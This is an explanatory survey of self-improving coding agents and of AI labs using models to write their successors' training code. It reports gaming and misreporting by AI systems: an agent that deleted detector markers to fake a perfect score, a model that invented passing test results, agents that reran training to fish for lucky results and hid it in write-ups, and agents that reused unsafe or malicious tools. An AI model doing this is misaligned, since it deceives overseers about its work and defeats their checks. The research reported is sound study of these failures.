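DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, solves as many problems as it can with its current library of functions, then rewrites the solutions in different ways to reveal code that they share. It adds to the library the shared pieces that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions. It also trains a neural network to guess which functions a new problem will need, which makes the next round of search faster.

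DreamCoder's new functions can use older ones, so it meets Haase's requirement. In one experiment, it built up a function for finding the *n*th largest number in a list. It could then sort a list with a short program that found the largest number, the second largest and so on. The same program takes 32 function calls in the original language, which makes it far too long for a blind search to find.

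The formula measures only whether a function is useful for writing the programs in the collection. Tests have to check whether those programs are correct. A function that deletes a user's files as a side effect could save as many symbols as a harmless one.

### Voyager's skill library

Language models are trained on so much code that they don't need to search for it blindly. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to write small programs that played the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 chose a task, such as making a pickaxe, and wrote a program for it. If the program failed, GPT-4 was given the error messages and the state of the game and tried again. Voyager used a separate request to GPT-4 to check whether the task was complete.

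If a program worked, Voyager saved it in its skill library with a short description. For each new task, Voyager looked up the five skills whose descriptions matched best and included their code in the prompt, so GPT-4 could call or adapt them. Voyager did not try to keep the library small, so any program that had worked once could stay.

When Wang and colleagues removed the library, Voyager's progress levelled off in the later stages of the game, when complicated items depended on many simpler ones. They also put Voyager in a new world with nothing in its inventory and gave it four tasks it had not done before. Depending on the task, it needed an average of about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with the library and about 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT, another agent, completed none of the tasks on its own but completed some with Voyager's library.

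The exact savings are uncertain because each task had only three attempts. Minecraft also suits this method unusually well. The recipe for a pickaxe is the same in every world, so a skill that worked once will probably work again. This is less true of code written for one company's website.

### Tools written during the work

Coding agents can also write tools for their current task. Live-SWE-agent, which Xia and colleagues released in 2025, starts each repair task with only a command line. After each step, the system prompts its language model to consider whether a new tool would help. The model might write a script that searches a large project and shows only the relevant lines, then use it for the rest of the task.

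With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved 75.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6% for a similar agent that did not write tools, a difference of 24 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has serious flaws, but they affect both agents, so the comparison is more informative than either score. The tools last for only one task, so this is a temporary improvement rather than self-modification.

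If the agent kept the tools, it would not have to write them again, but it would also keep their mistakes. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent that adopts a change early can use fresh feedback but may rely on incomplete evidence. Waiting allows more testing but delays the benefit. Either way, the tool should be judged by whether it helps on later tasks.

*SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on the same tasks with no skills, with skills written by people, and with skills the agents wrote themselves before starting. A skill here is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can consult during a task. The skills written by people helped considerably on average, though they worsened results on some tasks. The self-written skills brought no average benefit.

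The two systems wrote their skills at different times, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Voyager's. Voyager saved a program only after it had worked in the game, so its library contained information that GPT-4 lacked at the start. An agent that writes instructions before attempting a task can only record information it already has, including any errors. Self-written skills seem more likely to help when they record the results of attempts.

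### Faults in reused tools

A tool that is harmless in one task can cause harm in another. Suppose a user asks an agent to share a party invitation, and the agent writes a tool that uploads a file and creates a public link. A month later, someone asks the agent to send a salary report to the finance director. The agent finds its file-sharing tool, which worked before, and uses it to put the report on the public internet.

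Shao and colleagues tested for faults like this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of how agents that change themselves can become less safe. In one experiment, agents created tools for ordinary tasks and later reused them in situations where a careless design could do harm. They behaved unsafely in about two-thirds of cases. In another experiment, agents could adopt outside tools that looked useful but contained hidden malicious code, and they failed to reject these tools more than 80% of the time.

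These rates show that agents can't be relied on to notice the danger, even when built on leading models of the time. The rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the researchers chose situations in which a faulty tool would matter.

Reuse makes such faults harder to catch. When an agent writes code for a single task, a person may review it with that task in mind. If the agent instead calls an existing tool, the reviewer may see only the tool's name and a sensible-looking request. Other tools may also depend on the faulty one, so that one mistake affects jobs that seem unrelated.

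### Whether subprograms are the safer route

Turchin thought that writing subprograms was "probably safe for the AI" unless they became agents or tool AIs, which answer questions or carry out narrow requests. He contrasted this with an AI rewriting its core, which might crash it or force it to create a rival. His claim is about the AI's own safety, and people could still be at risk.

Adding a new tool is fairly safe for the agent itself, because it can usually delete a tool that fails and carry on. Agents that rewrite their whole scaffold risk much more. But the safety of adding a subprogram depends on what that subprogram is allowed to change. EURISKO's rules could edit almost anything in the system, so a bad rule could corrupt the ratings or memory of the whole program.

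For people, Turchin's exception for agents is too narrow. Neither H59 nor the file-sharing tool that made public links was an agent, but both did damage. H59 could write to the record that determined its own rating, and the tool could publish private files. In both cases, the damage came from the code's access, combined with a system that kept using the code.

Turchin's reason for worrying about agents came from the writer Gwern Branwen, whose 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will find it hard to stick with mere tools. On economic grounds, the essay argues that companies that use agents will tend to beat companies that don't, especially when decisions have to be fast or numerous, because an agent acts at once while a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it.

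Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which examples to learn from, what to calculate next and which experiment would be most informative. A system that only answers questions must do without these advantages or wait for a person to make the choices. "Want" in the title is a figure of speech, since the pressure comes from the people and selection processes that favour whatever works best.

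The argument is convincing for open-ended work but not for every subprogram. A function that adds up prices would gain nothing from choosing its own actions. Most routines in the DreamCoder and Voyager libraries are like this. They carry out a fixed procedure and then stop.

With language models, though, turning a tool into an agent can take very little code. Suppose a coding agent writes a tool that searches error logs and returns the matching lines. To make the tool explain the errors too, the coding agent adds a request to a language model. The explanations are often wrong because the model has seen only the log, so the coding agent lets the model choose other files to open. Finally, the coding agent lets the model run commands to test its explanations. The tool now chooses actions based on the results of earlier ones, which makes it an agent, although its name and description may not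 have changed.

Each of these changes would probably improve the score on a set of debugging tasks, so an evaluator that measures only success would accept them all. Turchin advised that an AI should keep the systems it creates much simpler than itself so that it can control them. The log tool would go against this advice, since the language model it calls may be the same one that runs the agent.

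A more practical safeguard is to limit what each tool can do and to make any increase in its access a separate decision. The original log tool needs permission to read one folder. The final version needs to read other files and run commands, and the system could ask a person to approve that extra access even if the agent had described the change as a better search. The permissions have to be stored where the agent can't edit them, as Lenat found with H59.

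## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits itself

A coding agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can write itself a new tool can in principle rewrite everything else around its language model. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces the first experiments to two systems, STOP and Gödel Agent. In STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), one program writes others, and the system revises it according to how well they perform. Gödel Agent both solves tasks and edits its own code in memory. Zhang and colleagues see a weakness in both systems, because being good at the tasks doesn't always make a system good at modifying itself. An agent that gets better at school maths, for example, may be no better at editing Python.

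SICA, the agent that Robeyns and colleagues built, avoids this problem because its tasks are programming tasks. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one sub-agent studies the archive and proposes a change, a second writes the code, and the system then verifies the result independently.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared at about the same time as SICA, also edits its own code and tests itself on programming. It can build on any earlier version, even a mediocre one, whereas SICA always builds on its best. The name combines Darwinian selection with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*. Schmidhuber's design requires a proof that a change will help, but Zhang and colleagues use tests instead.

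### One round of self-modification

The first agent was deliberately simple. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view, create or overwrite only whole files. The model's weights never changed, but the agent could edit the rest of itself, which was a folder of Python code.

Each round starts by choosing a parent from the archive. Zhang and colleagues give every agent a weight:

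$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The search therefore favours agents that solve more tasks and those with fewer working children.

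Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the parent's logs to find something to improve. This detail comes from an appendix; the paper's main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs. The model receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch the parent submitted and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.

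The o1 model also has access to the benchmark's private tests, which the agents never have while solving tasks, so it could in theory suggest changes that contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues read logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

Every child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it joins the archive, however low its score, and attempts 50 more. A child attempts another 140, for a total of 200, only if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the archive's top two. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so stopping early saved a lot of money.

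### Results

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds. A second run used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. In that run, the agents used Claude to edit themselves and o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, to solve the exercises. The success rate on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. In this table, the Polyglot scores come from the 50 exercises that guided the search:

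| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because each bad change made the next improvement harder. Always building on the best agent, as SICA does, worked much better but scored 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench. Two of the final best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a search that built only on the top scorer would probably have abandoned them.

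These comparisons have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system also cost about twice as much as either the version with a fixed editor or the one without an archive. For the same money, the version with a fixed editor could have run for many more rounds, although its gains had already tapered off.

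Part of the 30-point gain also came from starting with a crude agent. OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. The Darwin Gödel Machine nearly matched that score without anyone telling it which features to build. On Polyglot, it did far better than Aider, a popular agent that people had been improving for a year.

The SWE-bench score may also overstate the agent's general skill, since the search used those tasks to choose changes and picked the best of many agents. A fairer test is to run the finished agent on a different benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot exercises, twice as many as the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

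Changing the language model gave mixed results too. On SWE-bench, the final agent's code raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. On Polyglot, the agent evolved with o3-mini gained only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each about three of the 225 exercises. Zhang and colleagues count the Polyglot gains as further evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but gains this small could easily be chance.

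### The edits behind the best agent

Six edits separate the best SWE-bench agent from the starting one. The first made the agent check its patch before submitting it and try again, up to three times in all, if the patch was empty or changed only test files. The second let it view selected lines of a file, and the third let it replace specific text without rewriting the whole file. The third edit produced agent 24, and many later agents descend from it. The parent agent also wrote tests for each of these edits.

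After the fourth edit, the agent summarised older messages when a conversation exceeded the model's limit, then carried on. After the fifth, it wrote up to three patches for each task, ran the project's existing tests on each, and used a language model to choose the best. The sixth let each new attempt build on the earlier patches and their test results, and the agent used the language model to choose only when the top patches tied.

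These are sensible changes that an experienced programmer might have suggested at the start. Better file tools make the same work easier for the model, while writing three patches raises the score by using more computation on each task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

### How recursive it was

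The best evidence that the system became better at changing itself is the comparison with a version in which the starting agent did all the editing. In that version, only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% when improved agents did the editing, and the best score was 11 points lower.

This is a real feedback effect, but it may be mostly a one-off. A better editing tool helped with every later change, though replacing it again would probably help much less. Nothing in the results suggests that each improvement made the next one easier to find.

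The agents could not change the language model, the instructions to o1, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping children. Zhang and colleagues imagine a later version that rewrites its own training code and produces a new language model, but did not try this because of the cost. By the strict definition in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, these limits make the Darwin Gödel Machine only a precursor of recursive self-improvement.

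### Invented test results and missing markers

When an agent's conversation became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out imagined tool calls and results instead of using its tools. In one log, it invented a run of six passing tests. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log became part of the text the model read at later steps, so the agent went on as if its code had passed the tests.

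Zhang and colleagues then used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a way to stop the model from imitating tool calls. They added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text that the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2, with points for avoiding imitation and for actually using its tools.

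In 150 rounds, the search found two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67, and its line had made real progress, for example by deleting tool results from the model's text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. One of them removed the markers that the detector looked for, although the instructions said to leave them alone, so the agent got its score without solving the problem.

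The researchers could not have detected this from the score alone, and a rule that kept the highest-scoring agent would have chosen agent 114. They found out because the archive records which lines each child changed, and the edit behind the perfect score had removed the marker lines. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a structured format, so a reader could have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

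The agents could not see the detector's code while editing themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the detector. The search would have favoured the change either way, just as EURISKO favoured the rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

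An agent that solves tasks well may not produce good descendants when it edits itself. Wang and colleagues tested how well an agent's score predicted the best score among its descendants. On SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore judges a possible parent by its whole family:

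$$\text{promise of agent } a=\frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Suppose agent A solves 24 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 15 each, so the family solves 54 of 180, or 30%. Agent B solves 20, but its children solve 26 and 29, so its family solves 75 of 180, or about 42%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B as the parent, even though A's own score is higher.

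Wang and colleagues first removed the results that would have revealed the answer. This measure then had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score when agents with more test results counted more. When every agent counts equally, the correlation drops to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44, so the size of the advantage on SWE-bench is uncertain. On Polyglot, the family measure was clearly better with either weighting.

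The Huxley-Gödel Machine also uses its tests more carefully. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new child on a whole batch of tasks, even if the child fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time, and after each it either tests an existing agent further or creates a new one. It can also test and create many agents in parallel.

Wang and colleagues ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with up to 800 task attempts each. The starting agent solved 40.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA reached 50.0% before repeated errors stopped it, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%. The last two differ by only two tasks. The evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine saves computing time is much stronger. It used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 compared with 2,385 on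 Polyglot.

A longer run with 8,000 task attempts used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent solved 40.1% of tasks from a related collection not used in the run, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. This again roughly matched a leading human-designed agent, SWE-agent, which solved 39.6% using the same language model.

### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

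The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its tasks being programming tasks. In other fields, it would have the same weakness as STOP and Gödel Agent, and the fixed instructions to o1 would be wrong because they are written to produce a better programmer.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) puts two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. It can see earlier versions and their results, and it decides what to change.

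On Polyglot, this system did about as well as the original, improving from 8.4% to 26.7%. The larger differences came in other fields. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and another was to write the reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour, that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows the median score over five runs, on test tasks that played no part in the search:

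| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right one. The lead over the hand-adapted version was also small enough to be due to chance. Making the improvement procedure editable seems to have saved people the work of adapting the system to each new field, which is useful even if the final scores are no better.

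One experiment measured how well agents make improvements separately from how well they do a task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, stopped them from changing, and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for olympiad maths solutions. Their best graders gained 0.630 in accuracy. Neither the original meta agent nor agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced any gain. Transferring only the evolved meta agent produced a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent produced 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the procedure for making improvements.

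The evolved meta agents had added a record of scores across versions and a memory of what they had learned. In one note, an agent wrote that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. The agent attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous edit, and the next edit set stricter criteria for rejection.

This is better evidence of learning to improve than the original system provided, but the advantage was mostly a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a statistically insignificant difference. If the gains had been compounding, the gap should have widened.

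The language model and the tests remained fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine: learning from comparisons

All these systems build large archives of attempts, but the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine base each edit on a single failure. It is hard to tell from one failure whether the agent has a general weakness or the task was just unusual.

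*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Huxley version and adds two kinds of comparison. The system can show an agent its attempts at two different tasks and have it identify what they have in common. It can also show an agent how a member of another family approached the same task. If the other agent succeeded where the first failed, the first looks for the habit that made the difference and writes its own version of it instead of copying the other agent's code.

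Liu and colleagues gave the Mendel and Huxley versions the same starting agent, the same Qwen model and 200 task attempts each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% with comparisons and to 73.3% without, a difference of three tasks. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with comparisons and to 77.9% without.

The Polyglot agents, without further changes, then attempted harder tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The Mendel agent solved 26.7%, the starting agent 16.7% and the Huxley agent 13.3%. This suggests that comparisons helped the Mendel version find more general improvements, while the Huxley version may have overfitted to the Polyglot tests.

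One result makes the size of the benefit doubtful. The Mendel version reached only 74.6% on Polyglot when it made comparisons between tasks but not between families. That is below the Huxley version, which makes neither kind of comparison. Either comparing tasks lowers the score on its own, which seems unlikely, or scores vary by several points from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few repeated runs.

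Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, take the idea further by comparing the records of every agent that has attempted a task. In one population, the agents together solved 9 more of 60 tasks than the best agent did alone. The best agent therefore misses much of what these searches discover. On one task, 10 of 17 attempts ended with an empty patch, and allowing more retries did not reliably help. Comparing the records revealed the cause, a missing check at the end of the agent's routine.

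### Scores with newer models

The original results used language models that are now about two years old, and newer models score much higher. When Wang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent on GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.0% of their 60 SWE-bench tasks before making any edits. The starting agent in the Mendel experiments, which used a small Qwen model and also 60 tasks, solved 68.3%. That is well above the 50.0% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after two weeks of editing itself, although the Darwin Gödel Machine was tested on a larger set of tasks.

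Yan and colleagues report that a system of this kind, using DeepSeek models, scored 72.1% on the 200 SWE-bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues used and 96.7% on Polyglot. Their search did not use most of those tasks. The Mendel agent reached 96.9% on Polyglot when Liu and colleagues switched it to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores leave little room for further improvement on Polyglot.

Zhang and colleagues expected better models to make some of this engineering unnecessary, but thought agents would still need things like external memory and parallel attempts for harder work. Good scaffolds still make a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 45.0% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks with the simple starting scaffold, fewer than the much smaller Qwen model. It solved 75.0% with the scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine had developed using Qwen.

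## AI companies whose models write the code for the next models

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite everything around its language model but not the model itself, because training a new one would have cost too much. AI companies train new models all the time, and their existing models now write much of the training code, so each model helps to build its successor. This is self-modification on a far larger scale than in any of the experiments, though people still take part in every round.

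### How the loop works

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training texts came in a different order. She describes the idea to a coding agent, which writes the code, tests it and starts several small training runs. The agent watches the runs, fixes any that crash and reports the results. Another copy of the model behind the agent checks the code for bugs before it is added to the company's codebase. The researcher then decides whether the results are convincing, and the company decides whether to use the idea in its next large training run.

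At AI companies, people make the most important decisions about which changes to keep, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine a fixed rule decides. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or release a system. OpenAI's agents do a growing share of the coding and experiments but rarely any high-level planning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly use AI to write the tests and check the code too.

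Anthropic rates its research and engineering work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works alone. At level 4, the model does most of a task from a short request, with a person overseeing it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached level 5 in any area. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's busiest internal platform. A monitoring system there checks each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

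### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed figures. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code that never become part of the products.

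In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model may write 200 lines where a person would have written 50, and some of the code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but the company would not have spent that time on it, so the fixes didn't save four years on building the next model.

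Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Economists often model output as a product of two kinds of work, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If coding and all other work matter equally, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One reader replied to Kwa that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. If so, most of the extra code adds little.

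Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was lower, and there is good reason to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

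Anthropic gives each model it releases the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

The task stayed the same, so the rise from 3x to 52x is strong evidence of progress. But as with the kernels, the 52x figure depends partly on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training.

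Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes to its software. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users. That would make it a useful but partial safeguard, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms it raised. Anthropic's engineers had made the mistakes in this test. Claude might find its own bugs harder to notice, because whatever led it to write a bug could also lead it to overlook the bug in review.

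Claude does less well when it has to choose a direction. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen the wrong direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's choice only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore help researchers when they choose badly, but nobody knows at the time which choices are bad.

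Agents can already do the rest of some research projects if people choose the problem and define success. In one experiment, Claude agents looked for a way to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its supervisor and 100% if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

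### OpenAI's figures by type of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents finish a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varies widely between types of work. This table includes two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report:

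| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% exaggerates the models' progress if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understates it if they now trust the agents with harder tasks.

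Researchers find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top 10% used at least $23,000. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power.

But people still came up with most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, some ideas about pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) came out of conversations with the coding agent Codex. One researcher said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had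 no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These figures describe parts of the work, but METR tried to measure whether the models as a whole were improving faster. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

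The main public evidence comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's report at length.

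METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the use of AI explains around 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

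Informal polls at Anthropic gave a much higher number. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. It had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

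The estimate of 1.9 could be too high or too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which republishes part of the report in German, includes METR's reasons. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, in which case some of the acceleration was catching up. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated the models' practical impact.

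Other researchers can't check much of this. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but it says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

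It is unclear whether other companies show the same acceleration. OpenAI uses its own version of a similar index created by the research group Epoch AI. On OpenAI's version, the leading models it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. The two comparisons use different models and periods, so they don't contradict METR, but they are a reason not to assume that progress has doubled across the industry.

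### Agents working alone

If agents could do research without people, the loop would not have to wait for human decisions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this. The models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither had seen the paper on that method or could use the internet. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and a strong existing method to improve on.

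Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared the methods after equal training time and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not really improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on such agents would have to check every result, which would use up much of the time saved.

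Carrying out a good idea was also difficult. Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still could not match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method, got several bad results and gave up.

The test covers only one paper and may set a high bar. People published this method because it worked, and many other attempts by good researchers presumably failed. A person with the same starting point and 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found it either.

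Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 by a different method. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to review the agents' work as they would a conference submission. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for the language model and free use of the internet. The reviewers gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

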